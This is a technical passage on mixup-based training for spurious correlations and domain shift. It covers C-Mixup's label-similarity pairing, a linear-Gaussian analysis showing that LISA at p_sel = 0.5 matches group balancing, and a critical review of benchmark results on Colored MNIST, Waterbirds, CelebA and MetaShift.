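In *regression*, where the label is a number, pairing examples with the same label is of little use, since two villages, for example, almost never have exactly the same wealth. Pairing examples at random can also be harmful. An equal blend of two photographs of a chair, facing 0° in one and 180° in the other, would get the label 90°, although the chair faces that way in neither photograph.

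Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *C-Mixup*, draw partners at random but favor similar labels. For example i, the probability of choosing example j is

P(j | i) ∝ exp( −‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² / (2σ²) )

with the probabilities scaled to sum to one. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the probability falls as the labels move apart. With σ = 0.5, the value used for the wealth data below, a village one unit away on the wealth index is 14% as likely to be chosen as a village with the same wealth, and a village two units away is 0.03% as likely. A very large σ turns C-Mixup into vanilla mixup. With a very small σ, each example mixes almost only with itself or its near-equals, and the results approach those of ERM.

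C-Mixup uses no domain labels and no extra loss. It extends label-only pairing to numeric labels by pairing examples whose labels are similar, so it mixes domains only if examples with similar labels come from different domains. For example, if the label is wealth and all the richest villages are in one country, they would mostly be paired with villages from that country.

Yao and colleagues analyze a favorable case in which each example has a near-copy in another domain, with almost the same label but the opposite value of an irrelevant feature. Averaging the two equally cancels that feature. For a linear model of such data, they prove that C-Mixup has a lower error than random pairing or pairing by similar inputs if the noise is small and σ is suitably chosen.

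The C-Mixup paper reports results on five regression datasets with a distribution shift. The table gives results for the worst test domain, except for RCF-MNIST, where it gives the average. "Error" is the root-mean-square error, and R is the correlation between predictions and true values.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Shift | Measure | ERM | Vanilla mixup | C-Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
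| RCF-MNIST | Rotation of a clothing image | Color correlation reversed | Error (lower is better) | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.146 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth, from satellite images | New countries | R (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Crime | Violent crime rate | New US states | Error | 0.173 | 0.154 | 0.146 |
| SkillCraft | Video-game players' reaction delay | New skill leagues | Error | 10.18 | 9.21 | 7.36 |
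| DTI | Strength of drug–protein binding | Later years | R | 0.429 | 0.437 | 0.458 |

C-Mixup had the best result in every row, and it also beat seven other methods, including IRM and Group DRO. Its win on PovertyMap, a WILDS dataset, is the least certain. The standard deviation across the dataset's five splits of countries was 0.07 for both C-Mixup and ERM, more than twice the difference between their scores. Some of that spread may reflect differences in difficulty between the splits. The comparison with random pairing is more informative, because both versions used CutMix and differed only in how they chose partners. C-Mixup's choice of partners raised R from 0.46 to 0.53.

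On RCF-MNIST, C-Mixup removed part of the effect of a known spurious correlation between color and angle. In 80% of the training images, the color shifts from blue to red as the angle grows, and in the other 20% it shifts the opposite way. The test set swaps these proportions. C-Mixup ignores color when it pairs images, so only about a third of its pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%) combine the two patterns. ERM's error was 0.111 on test images that kept the training pattern and 0.162 after the swap. C-Mixup reduced the error after the swap to 0.146, which removes roughly a third of the increase.

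### The rules side by side

The annotations in this table are those that each method needs for the training set in addition to ordinary labels.

| Method | What it mixes | Annotations | Intended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainMix | A source image and a target image, with any labels | Domain; target images need no labels | Domain shift, with unlabelled target data |
| Just Mix Once | Same label, one misclassified early and one not | None, but a validation set with group labels for tuning | Subpopulation shift |
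| SelecMix | Same label and dissimilar vectors, or different labels and similar vectors | None | Spurious correlation |
| UMIX | Random pairs, with more weight on often-misclassified examples | None, but a validation set with group labels in the main results | Subpopulation shift |
| C-Mixup | Examples with similar numeric labels | None | Domain shift and spurious correlation in regression |

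## Theory: what a linear model says about mixing across domains

Intuitively, LISA's pairing rules might weaken a spurious correlation, but proving that they do requires a model simple enough to solve exactly. Yao and colleagues provide one in the LISA paper, and their theorems compare LISA with ERM and vanilla mixup. The formulas behind the theorems also allow a comparison with balancing the groups without mixing.

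### The Gaussian model

The model has two labels, 0 and 1, and two domains, G and R. In Waterbirds, 0 is a landbird, 1 is a waterbird, G is a land background and R is a water background. Each example is a vector x of p features. For each combination of label y and domain d (a group), x follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ(y,d). The covariance matrix Σ, which describes the variation around the mean, is the same for all four groups.

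| Symbol | Meaning | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Difference between labels within a domain | μ(1,G) − μ(0,G), which must equal μ(1,R) − μ(0,R) |
| Δ₀ | Difference between domains within a label | μ(0,G) − μ(0,R) |
| Δ̃ | Difference between labels with the domains pooled | Mean of all label-1 examples minus mean of all label-0 examples |
| α | Share of the data in each of the two small groups | Less than 1/4 |

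The small groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Both labels are equally common, and so are both domains, so each large group has a share of 1/2 − α. Averaging over the groups gives

Δ̃ = Δ − (1 − 4α)Δ₀

When α = 1/4, the four groups are the same size and the pooled difference equals the true one. When α is close to 0, the pooled difference also includes almost all of the difference between the backgrounds.

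For Gaussian data, a classical result is that the best classifier for a single domain weights the features by Σ⁻¹Δ. Yao and colleagues call this the invariant rule because the same weights are best in both domains.

The classifier in the model is linear. Least squares fits a score to the labels 0 and 1, and the classifier predicts 1 when the score exceeds 1/2. With unlimited data, the fitted weights, or slope, are

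b = Var(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y)

The classifier then predicts 1 when (x − E[x])ᵀb is positive. For every training method below, E[x] is the midpoint of the four group means. The length of b does not affect the predictions, so the methods' predictions can differ only because of the direction of b.

### Why vanilla mixup changes nothing

For ERM, the two ingredients of the slope are

Var(x) = Σ + 2α(1 − 2α)Δ₀Δ₀ᵀ + ¼Δ̃Δ̃ᵀ

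Cov(x, y) = ¼Δ̃

The three terms of the variance come from variation within groups, between domains and between labels. The last term affects only the length of the slope, because (A + c·uuᵀ)⁻¹u always points the same way as A⁻¹u. Dropping it leaves

ERM slope ∝ (Σ + 2α(1 − 2α)Δ₀Δ₀ᵀ)⁻¹Δ̃

The slope follows the pooled difference Δ̃, so it absorbs the spurious correlation.

Vanilla mixup draws the two examples of a pair independently. Mixing then multiplies both Var(x) and Cov(x, y) by the same factor, 2E[λ²], which is 0.6 when λ comes from Beta(2, 2). This factor cancels in the slope, so vanilla mixup has the same slope as ERM.

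Label-only pairing, in which the two examples share a label but their domains are random, also gives the same direction as ERM. Mixing multiplies the variance within each label by 2E[λ²] and leaves the difference between labels at Δ̃. Any benefit label-only pairing brings on real datasets must therefore come from something the linear model leaves out. This calculation extends the LISA paper, in which Yao and colleagues leave a theoretical guarantee for this variant to future work.

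### What LISA's two rules learn

Intra-label LISA blends one example from each domain. Given the label y and the ratio λ, the mean of the blend is μ(0,R) + yΔ + λΔ₀. The label shifts the blend by Δ, and the mixing ratio shifts it along Δ₀ regardless of the label. This gives

Var(x) = 2E[λ²]Σ + var(λ)Δ₀Δ₀ᵀ + ¼ΔΔᵀ

Cov(x, y) = ¼Δ

Intra-domain LISA blends a waterbird and a landbird from one domain, and the label of the blend is λ itself. Given the domain, the mean of the blend is μ(0,d) + λΔ, so

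Var(x) = 2E[λ²]Σ + ¼Δ₀Δ₀ᵀ + var(λ)ΔΔᵀ

Cov(x, y) = var(λ)Δ

In both cases the covariance contains Δ, not Δ̃. Dropping the ΔΔᵀ term as before gives one formula for both rules:

LISA slope ∝ (Σ + aΔ₀Δ₀ᵀ)⁻¹Δ

with a = var(λ) / (2E[λ²]) for intra-label LISA and a = 1 / (8E[λ²]) for intra-domain LISA. For Beta(2, 2), var(λ) = 0.05 and E[λ²] = 0.3, so a is 1/12 for the intra-label rule and 5/12 for the intra-domain rule.

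With unlimited data, LISA's slope does not depend on the share α, so it is the same whether the exceptions make up 20% of the data or 0.2%. At a = 0 the slope is the invariant rule Σ⁻¹Δ. As a grows, the slope puts less weight on the direction in which the domains differ, so the score responds less and less to a change of domain.

### The two theorems

Yao and colleagues use these slopes to compare worst-group errors. Their conditions involve the lengths ‖Δ‖ and ‖Δ̃‖, measured relative to the variation within groups, and ξ, the cosine of the angle between Δ and Δ̃ under the same scaling. A small ξ means that the direction given by the pooled data is misleading, which happens when the spurious correlation is strong.

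Theorem 1 concerns subpopulation shift. It states that, for any p_sel,

LISA's worst-group error < the smaller of the errors of ERM and vanilla mixup + a sampling term

The sampling term is of order p·log(n)/n + p/(αn) for n training examples. The theorem requires that

- ξ is smaller than both ‖Δ̃‖/‖Δ‖ and ‖Δ‖/‖Δ̃‖, by a margin proportional to α;
- E[λ²] / max(var(λ), 1/4) is at least ‖Δ̃‖² + ‖Δ̃‖‖Δ‖.

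In words, the spurious correlation must be strong, the exceptions must be rare, and the labels must not be too far apart. Another result gives a lower bound on the gap between ERM and intra-label LISA, and this bound grows as ξ falls.

The condition on λ is very restrictive. The variance of λ cannot exceed 1/4, so the left side is 4E[λ²], which is 1.2 for Beta(2, 2) and at most 2 for any distribution. With Beta(2, 2), ‖Δ̃‖ must therefore be below 1.1, which means that when exceptions are very rare, even the best linear classifier for the two large groups would misclassify at least 29% of their members. ERM's average accuracy on Waterbirds is 97%, so the condition fails there if the Gaussian model describes that dataset at all.

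Theorem 2 makes the same comparison for domain shift, where the test examples come from a new domain with the same Σ and label difference Δ but a different position. The condition on λ is unchanged, and the condition on ξ is stricter. The theorem also requires the new domain's offset from the training average to align with the pooled difference Δ̃, and limits how much that offset can align with the true difference Δ.

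The proof of Theorem 2 swaps the theorem's definitions of the two alignment measures and also assumes that the new domain's offset is as long as Δ̃. The restriction on the offset makes sense either way. LISA's slope depends on the training domains only through Δ₀, so there is no reason to expect LISA to help when a new hospital's scans differ in some unrelated way.

Another limit is that both theorems are informative only when the sampling term is small. The ResNet-50 that Yao and colleagues trained on Waterbirds passes 2,048 features to its last layer, and the smallest group has 56 images, so p/(αn) is about 37 even if only the last layer is trained.

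### Balancing without mixing

Suppose λ is always 0 or 1, with equal chance. Each "blend" is then just one of the two original examples, and all four groups appear equally often under either pairing rule. This is group-balanced sampling. Here var(λ) = 1/4 and E[λ²] = 1/2, so both formulas for a give 1/4:

balanced slope ∝ (Σ + ¼Δ₀Δ₀ᵀ)⁻¹Δ

Balancing alone therefore also replaces Δ̃ with Δ. The theorems allow this choice of λ, and their condition on λ is easiest to meet without mixing. They cannot show that LISA beats balancing, because they cover balancing as a special case of LISA.

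For any other symmetric distribution of λ, a is below 1/4 for intra-label LISA and above 1/4 for intra-domain LISA. Intra-label blends contain both backgrounds, so the background varies less between blends and the fit avoids it less. Intra-domain blends keep the full difference between backgrounds but average out some of the other variation, so the background stands out more.

The two deviations cancel when LISA uses each rule half the time. The value of a is then the average of the two, which is

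½ × (var(λ) + ¼) / (2E[λ²]) = ¼

because E[λ²] = var(λ) + ¼ for any symmetric λ. With p_sel = 0.5, the setting for Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, LISA thus has exactly the same slope as balancing without any mixing. This identity follows from the formulas in the LISA paper but is not one of its theorems. It does not prove that mixing is useless in a neural network, but it means that the linear theory gives no reason to prefer LISA to balancing at that setting.

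Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, reached a similar conclusion about intra-label mixing. They used the same Gaussian model for the features that reach a network's last layer. With unlimited data, subsampling and upweighting have the same solution for any data distribution, because both weight every group equally in the expected loss. Intra-label mixing has the same worst-group error as these two methods if Δ and Δ₀ are orthogonal in the sense that Δ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ = 0. The value of a then has no effect, because projecting onto Σ⁻¹Δ already removes the difference between domains. ERM has strictly higher worst-group error than all three.

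Welfert and colleagues also retrained the last layer of real networks, using a logistic loss instead of squared error. On Waterbirds, worst-group error was 9.9% with subsampling, 10.0% with upweighting and 10.0% with intra-label mixing, compared with 14.5% for ERM, which uses neither balancing nor mixing. On CelebA, mixing did slightly worse (22.9%) than subsampling (19.3%) and upweighting (21.7%), but all three did far better than ERM (56.7%).

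Teney and colleagues address the same issue by analyzing the pairing rule. They prove that pairing each example with one that has a different label makes the mix of labels more even, regardless of the data.

### An example with two features

None of these papers contains the following example, which is a calculation from the formulas above. Let Σ be the identity matrix, Δ = (2, 0), Δ₀ = (1, 3) and α = 0.05, and draw λ from Beta(2, 2). Feature 1 might measure the shape of the bird and feature 2 the background. A land background raises feature 2 by 3, but it also raises feature 1 by 1, perhaps because grass hides part of the bird. Measured from their common midpoint, the group means are:

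| Group | Share of training data | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 45% | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Waterbird on water | 45% | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Landbird on water | 5% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The pooled difference is Δ̃ = (2, 0) − 0.8 × (1, 3) = (1.2, −2.4). Feature 2 looks twice as informative as feature 1, although within either domain it carries no information about the bird.

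For ERM, 2α(1 − 2α) = 0.09, and the slope is (1.48, −1.55). For the other methods, the slope is Δ − kΔ₀, where k = 2a/(1 + 10a). Intra-label LISA, for example, has a = 1/12, so k = 1/11 and the slope is (1.91, −0.27).

The error in a group then follows from the normal distribution function Φ:

error in the small groups = Φ( −½ bᵀ(Δ + Δ₀) / √(bᵀΣb) )

error in the large groups = Φ( −½ bᵀ(Δ − Δ₀) / √(bᵀΣb) )

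For intra-label LISA, the large-group error is Φ(−0.707), or 24.0%. The table gives the results for all the methods, and its third column shows the weight on feature 2 per unit of weight on feature 1.

| Method | a | Weight on feature 2 | Error, small groups | Error, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, vanilla mixup or label-only pairing | – | −1.04 | **51.8%** | 7.7% |
| Invariant rule Σ⁻¹Δ | 0 | 0 | 6.7% | **30.9%** |
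| Intra-label LISA | 1/12 | −0.14 | 10.2% | **24.0%** |
| Balancing alone, or LISA with p_sel = 0.5 | 1/4 | −0.23 | 13.0% | **20.5%** |
| Intra-domain LISA | 5/12 | −0.26 | 14.3% | **19.3%** |
| Best linear rule for the worst group | ∞ | −0.33 | **17.1%** | **17.1%** |

Bold marks the worst-group error. ERM does no better than chance on the small groups. Both LISA rules more than halve its worst-group error, but so does balancing alone, with an error between theirs. However, average error on the training mix of groups rises from 12% for ERM to between 19% and 23% for the other trained methods.

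Theorem 1 does not apply here, because its condition on λ requires 1.2 to be at least ‖Δ̃‖² + ‖Δ̃‖‖Δ‖, which is 7.2 + 5.4 = 12.6. LISA still beats ERM comfortably, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The invariant rule does worse than every method except those in the first row. It ignores the background, so it cannot correct for the background's effect on feature 1. The best rule gives feature 2 just enough negative weight to cancel that effect. Yao and colleagues attribute LISA's advantage to its being closer to the invariant rule than ERM is. LISA is closer here, but moving it closer still would raise the worst-group error.

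Intra-domain LISA's small lead over balancing does not depend on mixing different labels. In-group mixup on balanced data also has a = 5/12 and the same 19.3% error, because it averages away the same amount of random variation. The ranking of the methods depends on Δ and Δ₀. With Δ₀ = (0, 3), the orthogonal case, balancing and both LISA rules tie at 15.9% error, while ERM's error is 49.8%. With well-separated labels, such as Δ = (6, 0) and Δ₀ = (1, 0.5), balancing narrowly beats both LISA rules.

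### Networks, limited data and other losses

A least-squares model describes only a single solution, not the order in which a network learns features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a two-layer network trained on data with a simple spurious feature and a harder, nonlinear feature that defines the label. It proves that the network learns the harder feature more slowly when the spurious one is easier. The analysis does not cover mixing, but it supports the assumption behind methods such as SelecMix and UMIX, which look for exceptions to the spurious correlation early in training. However, the network learns the two features over overlapping periods, so there may be no point when it has learned only the spurious one.

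Balancing methods that have the same solution in theory can also behave differently in real training. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that upweighting the groups lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI and, slightly, on Waterbirds, whereas subsampling worked well on Waterbirds. LISA and balancing may therefore differ in practice too.

Large models can memorise rare examples. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* proves that even a linear model can have a worst-group error of at least two thirds if it has enough features, the spurious feature is reliable and exceptions make up less than 0.05% of the data. The LISA theorems instead assume many more examples in each group than features. Mixing could help prevent memorisation, as Han and colleagues argue for UMIX, but their bound does not cover the worst-group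 error.

Welfert and colleagues found some sign that mixing helps in simulated Gaussian data. With very few examples, subsampling had a higher worst-group error than intra-label mixing because it throws data away. But upweighting, which keeps all the data without mixing, also avoided this problem.

Wrong domain labels reduce the benefit of both mixing and balancing. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) proves for a Gaussian model that the advantage of subsampling and upweighting shrinks steadily as more domain labels are wrong, and vanishes when half of them are. The formulas above imply that LISA also loses its advantage when the recorded domains are pure noise. The intra-label rule then becomes label-only pairing, and both it and the intra-domain rule have the ERM slope.

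The choice of loss matters most for vanilla mixup, which matches ERM with squared error but can do worse with the logistic loss that classifiers normally use. In *For Better or For Worse?*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) study a linear model on data with two features. One barely varies within a class, like a fixed background, while the other varies more but separates the classes better, like the object in an image. They prove that ERM with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, puts at least half of its squared weight on the object feature. Under vanilla mixup, the weight on that feature shrinks towards zero as the background feature becomes more uniform.

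Mixing makes a linear model favor the feature that varies least because it blends the labels. With ordinary labels, a larger score in the right direction always lowers the loss, so training favors the feature that separates the classes best. A blend labelled 70% waterbird has an ideal score, and scoring above or below it raises the loss, so relying on a feature that varies more leads to a higher loss. Chidambaram and Ge show that label smoothing, which softens the labels without mixing images, has the same effect.

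This suggests an advantage for intra-label pairs, which have no blended labels. Intra-domain pairs do have them, but the two examples share a background, so the background doesn't indicate how their labels were blended. The theorem covers neither pairing rule, because in its limiting case the background separates the classes perfectly, which leaves no exceptions for LISA to pair.

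## Experiments with planted or known spurious correlations

In the linear model, balancing the groups works as well as LISA with p_sel = 0.5. A neural network may behave differently, and the clearest way to find out is to use data with a known spurious feature. Yao and colleagues used four such image datasets: Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift.

### Where the correlations come from

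The Waterbirds correlation comes from pasting birds onto chosen backgrounds. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced the IRM penalty, also introduced Colored MNIST, an even more artificial dataset built from MNIST's handwritten digits. Digits 0–4 get one label and digits 5–9 the other. A random quarter of the labels are then flipped, and each digit is colored red or green, usually to match its label.

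In Yao and colleagues' version, color agrees with the label in 80% of the 30,000 training images. The shape of the digit agrees with it in only 75%, because of the flipped labels, so ordinary training favors color. In the 20,000 test images, color agrees with the label only 10% of the time. (The appendix of the LISA paper describes the training colors the other way round, which would leave the correlation intact at test time. The main text and ERM's score of zero both fit a reversal.)

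The flipped labels also limit worst-group accuracy to 75%, apart from chance variation. A model that reads every digit correctly reaches this accuracy in each group. In the original experiments, a network given only grayscale digits reached 73.0%.

CelebA has a naturally occurring correlation between hair color and gender. Among its 162,770 training photographs, 94% of the blond people are women, while people with darker hair are split almost evenly between women and men. The LISA paper has label and domain swapped in one table. It also names women without blond hair as one of two minority groups, although they are the largest group, with 71,629 images. Blond men are the scarce group, with 1,387.

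*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) also consists of ordinary photographs. Liang and Zou took images whose objects people had already listed and sorted each class into subsets by what else appears in the picture, such as "cat with sink". They then linked subsets that share many photographs, used an algorithm to represent the subsets as points, with strongly linked subsets close together, and measured the distances between the points.

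In the main MetaShift experiment, the training cats appear with sofas or beds and the training dogs with benches or bikes. *HSFM* (2026), which uses the same combination, lists 611 cats and 512 dogs for training. The test animals, 235 cats and 306 dogs, all appear with shelves.

No training setting contains both animals, so the intra-domain rule would have no pairs to blend. The intra-label rule can blend a cat on a sofa with a cat on a bed, but it never puts a cat in a dog's surroundings. LISA can therefore train the network to ignore the difference between sofas and beds, but its blends include no counterexample to the assumption that an animal on soft furniture is a cat.

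### Worst-group accuracy

The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs with different random seeds. Three of the competing methods are invariance penalties similar to IRM. V-REx penalizes differences in loss between domains, CORAL penalizes differences in the network's internal representations, and IB-IRM adds a second penalty to IRM that limits how much information the representation carries.

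| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 63.7 ± 1.9% | 47.8 ± 3.7% | 52.1 ± 0.4% |
| Upweighting | 66.0 ± 0.7% | 88.0 ± 1.3% | 83.3 ± 2.8% | not tested |
| Group DRO | 68.6 ± 0.8% | **90.6 ± 1.1%** | 87.2 ± 1.6% | 51.9 ± 0.7% |
| IRM | 70.3 ± 0.8% | 75.6 ± 3.1% | 77.8 ± 3.9% | 51.8 ± 0.8% |
| IB-IRM | 70.7 ± 1.2% | 76.5 ± 1.2% | 85.0 ± 1.8% | 52.3 ± 1.0% |
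| V-REx | 70.2 ± 0.9% | 73.6 ± 0.2% | 86.7 ± 1.0% | 51.6 ± 1.8% |
| CORAL | 69.5 ± 0.9% | 79.8 ± 1.8% | 76.9 ± 3.6% | 47.6 ± 1.9% |
| LISA | **73.3 ± 0.2%** | 89.2 ± 0.6% | **89.3 ± 1.1%** | **54.2 ± 0.7%** |

LISA ranks first on three datasets and second on Waterbirds. On Colored MNIST it is within two points of the highest achievable accuracy. The penalty-based methods perform inconsistently across datasets. V-REx, for example, almost matches Group DRO on CelebA but trails it by 17 points on Waterbirds. This supports Yao and colleagues' argument that it is hard to design a penalty that suits many kinds of data.

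LISA's lead over simpler methods is much smaller than its lead over ERM, and some of it depends on who ran the competing methods. On Waterbirds, LISA beats upweighting by 1.2 points, about the size of upweighting's standard deviation. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) reports 88.9% for Group DRO on CelebA, which would cut LISA's lead there from 2.1 points to 0.4.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reran 22 methods under one protocol. LISA narrowly came first on both Waterbirds and Colored MNIST. On Waterbirds it scored 87.0%, against 86.7% for reweighting the groups. On Colored MNIST it scored 71.1%, against 71.0% for resampling the groups, so the seven-point lead over upweighting in the table above nearly disappears.

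Bell and colleagues also built Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. LISA scored 88.5% on Citybirds, behind reweighting (90.5%) and Group DRO (89.5%). If changing the backgrounds is enough to reorder the methods, a lead of a point or two on Waterbirds is weak evidence that one method is better.

### Replacing LISA's pairs

Yao and colleagues tested whether LISA's choice of pairs matters by replacing it with vanilla mixup and with in-group mixup, which mixes only examples that share both a domain and a label. On the first three datasets, they also combined each alternative with upweighting.

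| Worst-group accuracy | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 52.1% |
| Vanilla mixup | 3.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 51.3% |
| In-group mixup | 24.0% | 68.0% | 58.3% | 52.7% |
| Upweighting, no mixing | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | – |
| Vanilla mixup + upweighting | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% | – |
| In-group mixup + upweighting | 71.6% | 87.1% | 87.8% | – |
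| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 54.2% |

Neither in-group mixup nor vanilla mixup does well without upweighting. But LISA drew equal batches from every group in the first three experiments, so the fair comparison is with the upweighted versions, which come close. With upweighting, in-group mixup trails LISA by 1.5 to 2.1 points, and vanilla mixup trails it by 1.5 points on Colored MNIST, 1.3 on CelebA and 3.6 on Waterbirds.

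Upweighting alone provides 66.0 of LISA's 73.3-point gain over ERM on Colored MNIST, 24.3 of 25.5 points on Waterbirds and 35.5 of 41.5 points on CelebA. Adding either kind of mixup to upweighting raises accuracy by about five more points on Colored MNIST and CelebA, but lowers it by one to two points on Waterbirds. The rest of LISA's gain comes from its pairing rules.

In-group mixup is a cleaner control than upweighted vanilla mixup because it uses none of LISA's pairs. If upweighting means drawing from four groups equally often, half of the random pairs in vanilla mixup satisfy one of LISA's two rules. In-group mixup scores 1.7 points below LISA on Colored MNIST and 2.1 points below it on Waterbirds. Both gaps exceed the spread between runs, which was only 0.2 points for both methods on Colored MNIST. This is some evidence that mixing across groups has a small benefit of its own.

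The images may not need to be blended. The method in *Correct-N-Contrast* uses the same two kinds of pairs as LISA but does not blend the images. It trains the network to give similar representations to images that share a label but not a domain, and different representations to images that share a domain but not a label. With true domain labels, it reached 90.1% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA, level with LISA. It also trains the classifier on the selected images, which changes the balance of the data.

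Yao and colleagues did not test training on LISA's pairs without mixing them. Teney and colleagues later added that control, and on Waterbirds the best pairing rule did no better than resampling.

### Tests on balanced data

Yao and colleagues also removed the correlation by giving every group the same number of training images.

| Balanced training data | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
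| ERM | 73.7% | 88.1% | 86.1% |
| Vanilla mixup | 74.3% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| LISA | 73.2% | 87.1% | 87.2% |

Vanilla mixup now beats LISA on all three datasets by between one and two points, and LISA has lost its large advantage over ERM. The remaining differences among the three methods are small and reported without standard deviations, so their order is uncertain. Yao and colleagues conclude that LISA's gains on the original data come from removing the spurious correlation, since a generally useful form of data augmentation would have helped here too.

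However, the same pattern would appear if LISA's advantage came from balancing the groups, because data that are already balanced would not benefit from it. ERM's scores on balanced data suggest this explanation. ERM reaches 88.1% on Waterbirds, about one point below LISA's result on the skewed data. It is about three points behind on CelebA and slightly ahead on Colored MNIST.

### Wider shifts in MetaShift

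MetaShift lets an experimenter vary the size of a shift. Yao and colleagues kept the training cats and the shelf photographs fixed and changed the settings of the training dogs. Their appendix lists only three sets of dogs for four distances, so the settings given below come from Liang and Zou.

| Training dogs appear with | Distance from shelf | Best competitor | LISA | Lead in points | Relative lead |
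|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet or bed | 0.44 | 80.1% (ERM) | 81.3% | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| Bag or box | 0.71 | 68.9% (Group DRO) | 69.7% | 0.8 | 1.2% |
| Bench or bike | 1.12 | 52.3% (IB-IRM) | 54.2% | 1.9 | 3.6% |
| Boat or surfboard | 1.43 | 34.2% (Group DRO) | 37.5% | 3.3 | 9.6% |

The relative lead grows more than sixfold between the first row and the last, partly because the competitors' accuracy falls by more than half. In percentage points, it nearly triples. Dogs are probably the worst group, in which case 3.3 percentage points corresponds to about ten of the 306 dog photographs. At the largest distance, every method's worst-group accuracy is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Yao and colleagues suggest that removing domain information matters more when the training and test settings are further apart. This is plausible, but four data points are weak evidence of a trend.

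The other methods' rankings on these shifts are unstable, which is another reason for caution. Liang and Zou tested five methods, not including LISA, at the same four distances, with 400 training images and only dogs in the test set. ERM was best at the smallest distance, and no method was consistently best across their tasks at large distances. At distance 1.43, IRM scored ten points higher than ERM in their experiment (34.1% against 24.0%) but about one point lower in Yao and colleagues'.

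### Measuring invariance

LISA stands for "Learning Invariant Predictors with Selective Augmentation", and Yao and colleagues tested whether its predictors are invariant, meaning that their outputs do not depend on the domain. In one test, they trained a simple classifier to guess the domain from the network's raw output scores. In another, they compared the distributions of scores across domains for images with the same label, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In both tests, a lower result indicates greater invariance.

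| Method | Domain guessed correctly, Waterbirds | Divergence, Waterbirds | Worst group, Waterbirds | Divergence, Colored MNIST | Worst group, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0% | 1.89 | 63.7% | 6.29 | 0.0% |
| Vanilla mixup | 94.5% | 2.91 | 56.2% | 4.74 | 3.1% |
| IRM | 95.1% | 1.12 | 75.6% | 7.76 | 70.3% |
| IB-IRM | 94.8% | 3.56 | 76.5% | 1.00 | 70.7% |
| V-REx | 93.3% | 3.79 | 73.6% | 3.19 | 70.2% |
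| LISA | 90.3% | 0.13 | 89.2% | 0.57 | 73.3% |

LISA has the lowest value in every column where lower is better. It also has the lowest values on the other two datasets, MetaShift and Camelyon17 (tissue images), and on three more measures, including how much the loss varies between domains.

The domain-guessing test is hard to interpret on Waterbirds because the type of bird predicts the background. ERM's unrounded figure is 94.99%, exactly the share of training images whose background matches the bird (4,555 of 4,795). This suggests that Yao and colleagues ran the test on the training images, which ERM can classify perfectly. A classifier that identified every bird correctly but ignored the background would also score 94.99%.

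LISA's lower figure could therefore mean only that it fits the training images less closely. If a classifier ignores the background and is right on a share a of the images in every group, the background can be guessed correctly from its predictions with probability 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a), which equals 90.3% when a is about 94.8%. The drop from 95.0% to 90.3% therefore doesn't show how much LISA uses backgrounds.

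The divergence is a better measure because it compares images with the same label, and LISA's advantage on it is large. This still does not show that invariance causes the higher accuracy. A model that fails on waterbirds over land will give them different scores from waterbirds over water, so the divergence partly measures the same failure as worst-group accuracy.

The divergence also does not reliably track accuracy across methods. On Colored MNIST, IRM has a higher divergence than ERM, but its worst-group accuracy is 70.3%, compared with 0% for ERM. On Waterbirds, IB-IRM and V-REx also have both higher divergence and higher accuracy than ERM.

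The comparison also leaves out upweighting and Group DRO, so it cannot show whether mixing makes a network more invariant than balancing does. Isolating the cause would require changing how much the outputs depend on the domain while holding the group balance fixed.

### From planted correlations to real shifts

In all of these tests, the experimenter knows which feature is misleading and tests the model on images where it misleads. A large gain in worst-group accuracy is therefore good evidence that a method weakens a known correlation. It provides little evidence about how often real data contain such a correlation, or whether a method that performs best on one dataset will do so on another.

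Bell and colleagues found that results on one benchmark often don't hold on another. Across the published scores of many methods, accuracy on Waterbirds was negatively correlated with accuracy on NICO++, another image dataset used for the same purpose. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

To explain such disagreements, they measured how much of a dataset's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

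K = log [ P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ERM model) ]

A high K means that reweighting the groups makes the correct labels in the worst group look much more probable. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 0.80 for Colored MNIST, but only 0.18 for an indoor/outdoor version of MetaShift and −0.47 for NICO++. It was also low for Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world on which image classifiers do worse outside Western regions. That failure is important, but methods designed for Waterbirds may not be suited to fixing it.

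Planted correlations are also simpler than most natural ones. *Spawrious* (2023) criticises Colored MNIST for lacking the complex backgrounds of real photographs, and notes that Waterbirds and CelebA don't test models on unseen domains. The four Waterbirds groups also vary internally. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group, worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the methods it compared.

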